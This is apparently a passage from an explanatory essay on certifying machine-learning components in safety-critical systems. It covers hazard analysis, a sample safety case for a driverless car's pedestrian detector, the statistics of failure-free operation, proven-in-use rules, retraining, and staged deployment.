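DO-178C, in use since 2011, has no provisions for machine learning. Sovrano and Masetti count it among the standards that ban AI at high levels of criticality. In practice, the obstacle is that engineers must trace code to requirements, which they cannot usefully do for millions of trained parameters.

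### Why developers should show it before anyone is exposed

Defenders of demonstrating acceptable risk in advance point out that some harms are permanent. A company can retrain a detector that failed to detect someone, but retraining can't undo the harm to that person.

Mass production makes the problem worse. Suppose a fault in a driverless car kills one person per 100,000 hours of driving. A single test car driving ten hours a day would take about 27 years to reveal it. A fleet of 10,000 such cars drives 100,000 hours every day, so the same fault would kill about one person a day until someone found and corrected it. A backup computer running the same software would not help, because it would make the same mistake at the same moment.

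Hazard analysis can find dangers before anyone is hurt. Nancy Leveson has developed this point furthest, and her white paper stresses that new technology often arrives faster than people gain experience with it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarizes her lessons, the first being that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". An unreliable pedestrian detector could be harmless in a delivery robot that is too light and slow to hurt anyone. A fast car could kill somebody even if every component met its specification, because of how the components interact.

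Leveson also defines a hazard in a way that helps designers, as a state of the system that will lead to an accident in the worst surrounding conditions. For example, a car going too fast to stop for a person it has not yet detected is a hazard. A child who runs into the road is not a hazard in this sense, because engineers cannot control the child. They can prevent the hazard by limiting the car's speed wherever parked vans block the view.

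To find such states, they examine each action of the controller and ask how it could go wrong. Dobbe lists four ways: the action is unsafe in itself, it is missing, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or not long enough. Asking whether emergency braking could come at the wrong time leads to the one-second delay in Uber's software before the Tempe crash. Engineers could have asked that question before anyone died, although its importance is easier to see afterwards. Uber's engineers may also have known about the delay and accepted it to reduce false alarms.

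A Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016 is a clearer case. The car was on Autopilot when it drove into a truck crossing the road ahead, killing the car's driver. Dobbe quotes the accident investigators' finding that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing". The limitation was part of the design, and trucks crossing a road are not unusual. An analysis could have led either to a better vision system or to a rule limiting Autopilot to situations where such an error cannot create a hazard.

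This kind of analysis also answers part of Wildavsky's objection that anticipating dangers requires knowledge nobody has. Engineers assume that the detector will miss some pedestrians and work out what the rest of the car must do when that happens, so they don't have to predict which ones it will miss. They still need to know the surroundings well enough to judge what happens next, which is harder on a city street than in a factory.

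Some evidence that most faults are there to be found comes from a British study of 34 incidents, mostly in chemical plants and machinery, which IEC reproduces:

| Stage at which the main cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |

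The first three stages account for 65 per cent of the failures, all built in before the system entered service. The sample is small and provides no evidence about learned components, and an analyst would not necessarily have noticed these faults before service. Still, the large share for specification is consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation, where the remaining accidents come from what people failed to foresee. The share for later changes should worry anyone who plans to correct a detector by frequent retraining.

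Leveson's views only partly support the standards, though. According to Dobbe, she thinks there may be better ways to understand risk than probabilistic analysis and prefers constraints that the system must never violate. She would probably care less about which failure band a braking function falls into than about whether the car can ever go too fast to stop within the stretch of road its sensors cover. The case for demonstrating acceptable risk in advance therefore does not depend on the numbers in the standards being right.

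Its defenders also value explicit safety claims because other people can check them before approval and can later prove them wrong. No one can prove a company wrong if it says only that it takes safety seriously and will fix whatever goes wrong. If it says that its detector finds 99.9 per cent of pedestrians at 20 metres, an assessor can ask for the test results, and a few months of street recordings may show that the figure is false.

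### A short safety case for the pedestrian detector

Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that an auditor can check every document a standard requires without seeing an argument for why those documents show that the system is safe. The standard's writers had an argument in mind, but it relied on assumptions, such as safety functions being fairly simple. When a learned component breaks those assumptions, the documents don't show it.

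A safety case explains in writing why a system's risk is acceptable. IEC accepts one as a way to show conformity with IEC 61508. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim.

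For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that on a listed set of streets, in dry daylight and at no more than 30 km/h, the car injures pedestrians no more often than an agreed rate. A very short case for it could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports at least 99.9% of people near the car's path before they are 20 metres away. | The car can stop in about 10 metres, so a report at 20 metres leaves time to spare. | Braking tests; detection results by distance, clothing, posture and lighting |
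| The test recordings resemble what the car will meet. | A team that had no part in the training recorded them on the same streets in all seasons. | Comparison of the recordings with street surveys; a list of known gaps |
| If the detector misses someone, the car will usually stop anyway. | A laser scanner triggers the brakes for any large object ahead and uses neither the camera nor the training data. | Track tests with the detector switched off; a search for conditions that could defeat both |
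| The car stays within the stated conditions. | It slows down and parks when the light fades or the road gets wet. | Tests at dusk and in rain |
| Ghost braking stays below its own agreed rate. | The car brakes hard only if several frames in a row show a person. | Supervised driving on the listed streets |

The 10 metres in the first row are the car's stopping distance at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. If the car takes half a second to react, it travels about 4.2 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 8.3² / (2 × 6) ≈ 5.8 metres. The remaining 10 metres give the detector another 1.2 seconds of images in which to find someone it missed at first.

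Writing the case out like this also makes its weaknesses easier to see. The requirement for several frames in the last row uses up part of the 1.2 seconds, so the engineers who reduce ghost braking have to talk to those who work on missed pedestrians. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the third row's scanner and the detector gives the right result only if the two fail independently, which is the problem Downer describes for aircraft. For example, both might miss someone lying in the road, who could be too low for the scanner and too unusual for the detector.

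The second row is the hardest to defend. A reviewer could ask whether the recordings include anyone in a yellow coat. If not, the developer can collect more recordings, or keep the car away from construction sites until it has them. Adler and Klaes give a similar example from industry, in which an infrared camera has to detect workers. The case has to include the assumption that the workers' body heat shows through their clothes, and the operator may have to restrict what they wear. Even with a table, though, a reviewer can ask only about conditions that somebody has thought of.

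### Paperwork, process and unchecked evidence

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that this safety case had missed the most important dangers and that a careful one could have prevented the accident. The people responsible had treated the safety case largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe.

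The Nimrod is the standard example used against safety cases, and a serious one. A document written to confirm what people already believe can be worse than none, because it stops others from looking for problems. People still have an incentive to write such documents. Of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 12 said they prepare safety cases to comply with a standard, a regulation or a contract, and one of them (P10) said this was the main reason.

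However, the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case wrongly concluded from the aircraft's decades of service that it was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate them on the risks.

Practitioners have also found a remedy for the bias. Reviewers write down specific reasons why a claim might be false, called defeaters, and the authors have to answer each one. The question about yellow coats is a defeater. Another interviewee, P02, had worked on safety cases for several releases of a product before the team tried this. The team then found about 25 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and it also supports the critics, since the earlier safety cases had presumably all looked complete.

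Another objection is that rigour in development does not measure risk. Adler and Klaes, who favour safety cases, raise this objection to integrity levels. The standards do not specify how effective any of their software measures is and contain no metric for it, so nobody can check whether a new set of measures for machine learning would be as effective as the old set for hand-written code. The available figures show much the same gap as the ImageNet comparison. A level 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and learned models for common classification tasks typically fail at least ten times as often.

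Defenders can reply that no method could measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours before approval, so requiring measurement would rule out conventional aircraft software too. That software's accident record suggests that rigour works, even if no one can say how well. The reply is good for conventional software but weak for learned components, which have no comparable record. For these, Adler and Klaes would drop fixed lists of measures and have the developer argue in each case why the chosen measures are enough. The developer of the pedestrian detector would then have to defend the 99.9 per cent figure with evidence about the detector itself, not just about its development process.

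That evidence may be wrong, and P2 and P6 told Fresz and colleagues that certifiers have so far checked only its conformity. This has mostly been a reasonable division of labour for a relay or a line of code. For learned models, the researchers see two ways to divide the responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that the evidence is correct, but they can hardly do so at present for computer-generated explanations of a model. Or certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced the evidence, but they would need a deep knowledge of machine learning.

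Having more independent people check a system would partly answer this objection. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sets minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate, audit and assess a system. In the example above, an assessor could also run the detector on recordings that the developer has never seen. This would test the claim itself and not just the documents, though only for the kinds of scene in those recordings. The objection is to how certifiers have worked so far, and it would apply equally to a manufacturer's reports on operating experience.

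### How practitioners gain confidence in a safety case

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work with real safety cases about how they decide whether to believe them. The interviewees came from the team's own professional networks. Most worked in North America, nine had experience with safety cases for cars, and on average they had done this kind of work for 16 years.

All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, but review can be shallow. Only five described a form in which the reviewer checks whether the conclusion follows at each step of the argument, and P16 thought people trust review too much. Twelve used defeaters, and they mostly liked them but did not know when to stop looking for more. Nine used checklists, which often came from a standard such as UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles.

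Researchers have also proposed ways to calculate confidence. Typically, an analyst assigns a probability to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines them into a single figure for the top claim. Thirteen of the 19 viewed these methods negatively, only one viewed them positively, and just two had used them on a real system. Some said that a number with no basis in reality is worse than none, because managers may believe it. Others did not know what to do with the result, such as whether raising it from 0.82 to 0.87 with more work would be enough to put the system into service.

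Some research supports the sceptics. Diemert and colleagues describe how Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples from publications on methods for quantifying confidence in safety cases. Graydon and Holloway mostly failed, or got implausible results, and advised against relying on the methods for decisions about critical systems without further validation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also concludes that practitioners have significant doubts about getting a reliable overall probability, although it tries one of the methods on a safety case about AI and cyberattacks.

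The standards set targets as precise as one failure in a billion hours, but people mostly judge the argument that a system meets its target by reading it and discussing it with colleagues. That may still be the best available method. Seventeen of the 19 said assessing confidence had helped their projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended. But only six had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system. More often, people used them to explain the state of the safety case to managers and others.

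In 2008, ten engineers at three Swedish car companies expected safety cases to help with communication and to create extra work, and the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed 16 years later reported both. Few of the 52 practitioners in a 2012 survey used diagrams or other structured notations for their arguments, whereas 17 of Diemert and colleagues' 19 interviewees had experience with them. Arguments have probably become easier to follow as a result. But all of these studies asked practitioners for their opinions, and none compared people's confidence in a safety case with how the system later performed.

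## How much failure-free operation can prove

How much an accident-free record proves depends on how rare accidents are supposed to be, which in critical systems is very rare. Such a record seems easier to judge than a safety case. If a driverless car has covered a million miles and hurt nobody, an assessor can count the miles without following an argument about the detector.

### Three divided by the failure rate

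Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no influence on the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn).

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need a record so long that a car with a rate of p would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing it. They set exp(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and so

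n ≈ 3/p.

To show with 99 per cent confidence that a car's failure rate per mile is below p, the car must drive about 4.6/p miles without a failure. The percentage describes how severe the test was, not the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applies this to American roads. Human drivers there had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless taxis had driven about as far by June 2026, according to Fortune, but in commercial service.

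The 275 million miles are a minimum, because this assumes that nobody dies. If deaths do occur, engineers have to estimate a rate from them. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car would have to drive 11 billion miles to show, by the usual statistical standards, that it is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. This would take the same test fleet about 500 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, each for a different degree of improvement, and criticizes all these calculations for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few.

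Testing for less serious events takes far less driving. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car matches them. The test fleet could drive that in two months. But this would be little evidence about deaths unless the driverless car's injuries were fatal about as often as those in ordinary crashes. A car that handles everyday traffic well but fails in rare situations might have a quite different ratio of deaths to injuries.

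For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the formula gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a probability of about 0.1 that a system which just meets the target will fail catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. This implies about 100 million flight hours, so the fleet could fly until retirement without such a failure and still have only a thirtieth of the hours needed.

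Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

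### Even odds after a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini also asked a more practical question. If a program has run for some time without failing, how likely is it to keep going? They used Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a prior belief about the failure rate and update it as data come in. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they treated every failure rate λ as equally plausible at first. After t₀ hours without a failure, low rates have become more plausible than high ones, and the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this belief gives

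∫ exp(−λt) · t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. It has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving another 9,000 hours, and a 95 per cent chance of surviving only about another 53.

This agrees with the simpler formula, though it may seem too pessimistic for a clean record. With 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 hours without a failure show only that the program fails fewer than three times per 1,000 hours on average. A program that failed nearly that often would probably not run for another 1,000 hours without failing.

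Littlewood and Strigini admit that an observer who knows nothing in advance is rather unrealistic, so they also worked out what an observer would have to believe before testing. In one of their examples, a program must have a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. An observer who then accepts the program must have given it a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours before the test. The test added only four percentage points, so nearly all the observer's confidence came from what they already believed.

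### Fixing failures and extrapolating the trend

Defenders of operating experience could object that they expect the system to improve as engineers fix its failures, so they never meant to wait for a failure-free record. Statistical models called reliability growth models estimate such a system's current failure rate from the lengthening intervals between failures.

These models work quite well for modest targets, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was about 290 time units, and the total running time so far was 22 times as long. After 130 failures, the mean had risen to about 1,050, but the running time was now 70 times as long. Improvement slows because engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures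 first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long this process would take to reach the aviation target. They used data from an experiment with six programs and assumed that each would keep improving at the same pace. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years on average. For the others, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

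The models also mostly assume that every fix works. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the corrected program for a long time without any failure that the fix caused, so confidence again depends on failure-free operation.

Developers of driverless cars can extrapolate a similar trend, the fall in how often per mile a human driver has to take over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider this trend useful for planning a test programme but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

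### How prior confidence shortens the test

If evidence from design and analysis gives good reason to expect a safe system, a shorter test should be enough. But it is difficult to express that expectation without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly any engineer could justify one. When the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that someone may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

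Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Many full prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

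Zhao and colleagues apply this to the comparison with American drivers. Suppose that before any road test, the developer can justify 90 per cent confidence that the car's death rate is at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The developer wants 95 per cent confidence in a much weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a death rate of at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

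In the least favourable case, the 90 per cent sits exactly at ε and the other 10 per cent just above p, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. The developer therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough and needs odds of 19 to 1. A safe car survives n miles without a death with probability exp(−εn), and a slightly unsafe one with probability exp(−pn). The clean record thus multiplies the odds by

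exp((p − ε)n).

Raising confidence from 90 to 95 per cent means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1. This takes 69 million failure-free miles, a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock require. If the developer can justify only 10 per cent initial confidence, the odds have to grow from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, and the car needs 476 million miles.

The saving is real, but the 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. If the developer had started at 95 per cent, the formula would have required no driving. Most of the case for the car rests on the work done in advance, so an assessor should spend most of their effort examining that work.

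Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90 per cent could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would base the figure on the share of similar past systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. The laser scanner in the pedestrian example is a subsystem of this kind, though its blind spots would limit the figure.

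A development method's good track record also proves less than people tend to think. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in a row, that probability is 90 per cent. But success here means that a product achieved the required reliability, and few developers of learned systems could name eight products known to have done so.

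The conservative method can also require more driving than the alternatives. Suppose the cars kill 43 people, and the developer wants to show a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers. Ordinary Bayesian statistics with a flat prior would require about 6 billion miles, while the conservative method, starting from the same 90 per cent as before, would require 79 billion. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than ε, because the developer gave no reason to believe the rate is lower than that.

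All these results assume that failures in different miles are independent. A car that fails to recognize yellow coats may miss several road workers in one afternoon and then none for the rest of the month. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to such cases. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure in the future, which operators often want to know.

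### The proven in use route

Functional safety standards already accept operating records in some cases. Under IEC 61508, developers normally follow all the requirements for the relevant integrity level, but a component developed in another way can instead qualify as "proven in use" if it has run for a long time without trouble. An annex to the standard gives the amount of operation needed. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, shows that the figures come from the same formula, 3/p for 95 per cent confidence.

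Each integrity level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, so the answer depends on which end of the range is used for p. Analog Devices finds that the standard's figure for level 2 uses the lower, stricter end. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the upper end. The table below extends both calculations to all four levels, for functions that work continuously.

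| Level | Failure-free hours, strict end of the range | Failure-free hours, lenient end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 2 | 30 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 300 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 3 billion | 300 million |

The strict figure for level 4 is 3 billion hours, the same as for the aviation target. The annex is informative, so developers don't have to follow it. It is also somewhat at odds with the IEC's doubts about putting a probability on software failures.

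ISO 26262 also has a proven-in-use route, but it requires only 70 per cent confidence. A carmaker needs 12 million hours without a failure to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, compared with 30 million at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would accumulate 12 million hours in four months. But at 70 per cent confidence, a component that just misses the target has a 30 per cent chance of passing.

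The European railway standard EN 50129 recommends 1 million hours and at least two years of experience for levels 3 and 4, together with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) notes that the standard does not explain this figure. By the 3/p formula, a million failure-free hours support a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only level 1 in IEC 61508. Most of the confidence in a level 3 or 4 system must therefore come from the analysis and the records.

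The hours count only if the component and its use have stayed the same. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) considers this route acceptable for learned components in principle, but says the software's binary file and the processor must be identical to those in the record. Under IEC 61508, the record must also cover a long period, for example a year or more. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding. Users need a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, and records of every firmware revision.

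According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, IEC 61508 accepts only experience with an identical system under identical conditions of use. Analog Devices describes the requirement on conditions of use less strictly, saying that a developer may analyse the impact of any differences between the old and new environments. A carmaker who wants to use a freeway record for city streets would have many differences to analyse.

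Ladkin shows how easily an assessor can miss a relevant difference. A developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, and had taken care to avoid such a dependence. When the assessors jammed the signals, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with good reception would not have revealed the dependence.

Ladkin adds that a failure-free record is good evidence only if someone would have noticed and recorded any failure. Fatal crashes are easy to notice. But if a pedestrian detector misses someone who then steps back onto the pavement, the miss may go unrecorded, so a long record without reported misses could simply mean that nobody was checking.

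### What retraining does to the record

Retraining changes a learned component's binary file, so under the strict rule the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero. Suppose the fleet of 10,000 cars drives 2.5 million miles a day. It needs 110 days to drive the 275 million miles the test requires. If the company releases a retrained detector every six weeks, each version drives only about 105 million miles, so no version completes the test.

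The company could release updates less often, but then known faults would stay on the road for longer. Zhao and colleagues mention another possible defence. If a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents and never changes, the whole car's accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part is updated. They call this only a first approximation, because a retrained detector makes different mistakes, which the safety subsystem may not catch as well as it caught the old ones.

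Salako and colleagues consider it too strict to discard the old record completely. Small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do, so experience with the old version is still relevant. They propose a "confidence in improvement" argument, in which the developer gives a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. The developer could support this with evidence that engineers had, for example, removed known defects, built the new version with better methods, or added an independent safety monitor.

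The argument is clearest for the monitor. If it can only add a safe action, the new system fails only in situations where the old one failed, whatever the failure rates are. In the pedestrian example, this covers missed pedestrians but not ghost braking, which would need a separate argument.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how far one version's driving record can support a safety claim about the next. In their example, the old version started with the same 90 per cent prior confidence as before and has driven 69 million miles without a death. The developer wants to make the same claim about the new version.

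| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, even with 80 per cent confidence that it is an improvement. This is because the old version had its own evidence of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, while the new one has only the comparison with its predecessor. If the developer can justify the original 90 per cent for the new version too, it may be better to make that case directly.

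According to Salako and colleagues, a developer's confidence that retraining has not made a detector less reliable should depend on how often similar changes have made similar systems less reliable. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, a developer who starts without any other evidence would need 98 harmless updates in a row to justify 99 per cent confidence. To know that an update had not made fatal crashes more likely, the developer would have to drive each version for hundreds of millions of miles. Most of the confidence would probably have to come from tests on saved scenes, despite their gaps.

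### Why the result cuts both ways

Testing alone cannot demonstrate, before a system is used, that it meets a very strict safety target. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers will also need simulation and other methods, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers allow much longer simulated tests. However, the main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted, including the part that decides which results are correct. Engineers using a simulated street would also have to show that its pedestrians look enough like real ones.

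Testing in advance works well for modest targets. A safety valve at the lenient end of level 2 has to work about 300 times in a row. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 realistic tests, which is feasible if each one is short. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to reduce the remaining risk. A carmaker could similarly add a backup so that the learned detector has to meet only a failure rate that tests can demonstrate, as long as the two do not fail in the same situations.

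Littlewood and Strigini complain that others have used their result to defend certification without numbers, on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. They think the lack of evidence should reduce confidence in the system. One option they had proposed was to set a less strict requirement at the start of a system's life and decide openly, as a political question, whether that risk is acceptable.

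Operating experience also takes a long time to show that a system is safe. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would kill three people on average in 275 million miles, so a company that skips the advance safety work and relies on the car's operating record may learn through those deaths that its car is no safer than a human. For an aircraft system, even the lifetime of a large fleet may be too short to demonstrate safety. Experience does reveal very dangerous systems much sooner. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have its first fatal crash after about 9 million miles on average, far fewer than it takes to show that a good car is safe.

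## Starting small and expanding as evidence grows

Very dangerous systems tend to fail early, and staged deployment makes use of this. The developer first shows that the risk is acceptable for a small amount of operation, and the regulator allows that much. If nothing goes wrong, the record becomes part of the argument for allowing more. People who want safety demonstrated in advance still get a demonstration before the first trip, though a more modest one than the standards require. The system also enters service before the argument is complete, as people who trust experience prefer.

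Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put this practice into mathematical form. They use "bootstrapping" to mean that a little confidence permits a little operation, which produces more confidence. A developer who follows their method might claim that, with 90 per cent probability, the self-driving functions of the fleet will cause no accidents over the next year, and does not have to claim that a car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles. A regulator can use the one-year claim to decide whether to allow operation that year, and an insurer can use it to set a premium.

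### Doubt about the safety claim itself

Staging would have little point if a regulator could fully trust the argument for a new system. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini show how much a small doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a new aircraft type has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe per flight. If the claim is wrong, the assessor thinks the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. The risk on the next flight is then at most

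0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The worst-case figure is 10,000 times the official one, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. Lowering the claimed figure to one in a trillion would not change the result unless engineers also reduced the doubt. Accident-free operation slowly reduces the risk that the assessor has to assume. An assessor who starts with 80 per cent confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 accident-free flights before the worst-case figure falls to 10⁻⁴, which is still ten times the claim.

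In their talk *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) recommend adding a backup argument that makes a weaker claim with higher confidence. For the car with the pedestrian detector, a low speed limit could support such an argument, since a slow car does less harm even if the detector is much worse than its developer thinks. They also suspect that regulators and companies rarely put a number on their doubt because nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives".

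### How far a clean record reaches

Let P be the prior confidence that a system has no dangerous design fault, so that its design will never cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, which has probability 1 − P, it fails on each trip with some unknown probability q. The system has completed T trips without a mishap, and a regulator wants to know how likely it is to complete another kT without one.

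A system with failure probability q gets through T trips with probability x = (1 − q)ᵀ, and through the past and future trips together with probability xᵏ⁺¹. A system without faults gets through all of them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next kT trips go well, given that the first T did, is

R = (P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x).

Since q is unknown, x is too. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which here means choosing the x between 0 and 1 that makes R smallest. They don't need to consider mixtures of several failure rates. The average of xᵏ⁺¹ is never smaller than the (k+1)th power of the average of x, so a mixture cannot give a worse result than a single rate.

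R equals 1 when x is 0, because a faulty system would certainly have failed already, so the clean record rules out a fault. It also equals 1 when x is 1, because the fault is then so rare that it won't matter over the next kT trips. The dangerous faults are those with x between 0 and 1.

For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the formula becomes

R = (0.9 + 0.1x⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.54x⁵ + 0.05x⁶ = 0.09, so x ≈ 0.69 and

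R ≈ 0.911 / 0.969 ≈ 0.94.

The worst fault is therefore one that would cause about one mishap in 2.7 times as much operation as the system has already completed. A system with this fault had a 69 per cent chance of running without a mishap so far, but would be likely to have one over the next five periods.

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. In this example, a regulator who accepts a 6 per cent risk has a horizon of five times the past operation. To reduce the risk to 5 per cent over the same horizon, P has to be 0.92. With that value of P, an observer who has seen 1,000 hours without a mishap can be 95 per cent confident of another 5,000, compared with only another 53 for an observer with no prior knowledge.

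### What happens when the fleet grows

With a fixed number of vehicles, the horizon converts directly into time. If k is 5, two months without a mishap are enough to justify the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot. But a growing fleet completes the same amount of operation in less time.

Suppose vehicles enter service at a steady rate and each one drives equally far per month. The number of vehicles then rises in proportion to time, and the total distance driven rises with its square. After a time t without mishaps, the horizon ends at the time t + h when the total has grown to k + 1 times its present value:

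(t + h)² = (k + 1)t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

For k = 5, h is 1.45t, so one clean year covers about the next year and five months instead of the next five years. The formula doesn't depend on the rate of production, but it assumes that the rate stays constant. If the manufacturer quadruples production after five years, the horizon falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to return to 7.2.

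Bishop and colleagues also work through an example with a fleet of autonomous vehicles on a restricted site. Five vehicles run for 24 months, which makes 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, this supports another 600 vehicle-months, which the five vehicles alone would take ten years to use up. If the manufacturer instead adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. A regulator might prefer the slower start because it leaves more time to analyse the record and decide what to allow next.

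The table shows some of their results. The middle columns give the prior confidence P that a developer needs to reach each of three levels of final confidence, and the last column gives h as a multiple of the elapsed time.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | P needed for 90% | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% | Horizon in calendar time with steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
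| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.05t |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.45t |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.095t |

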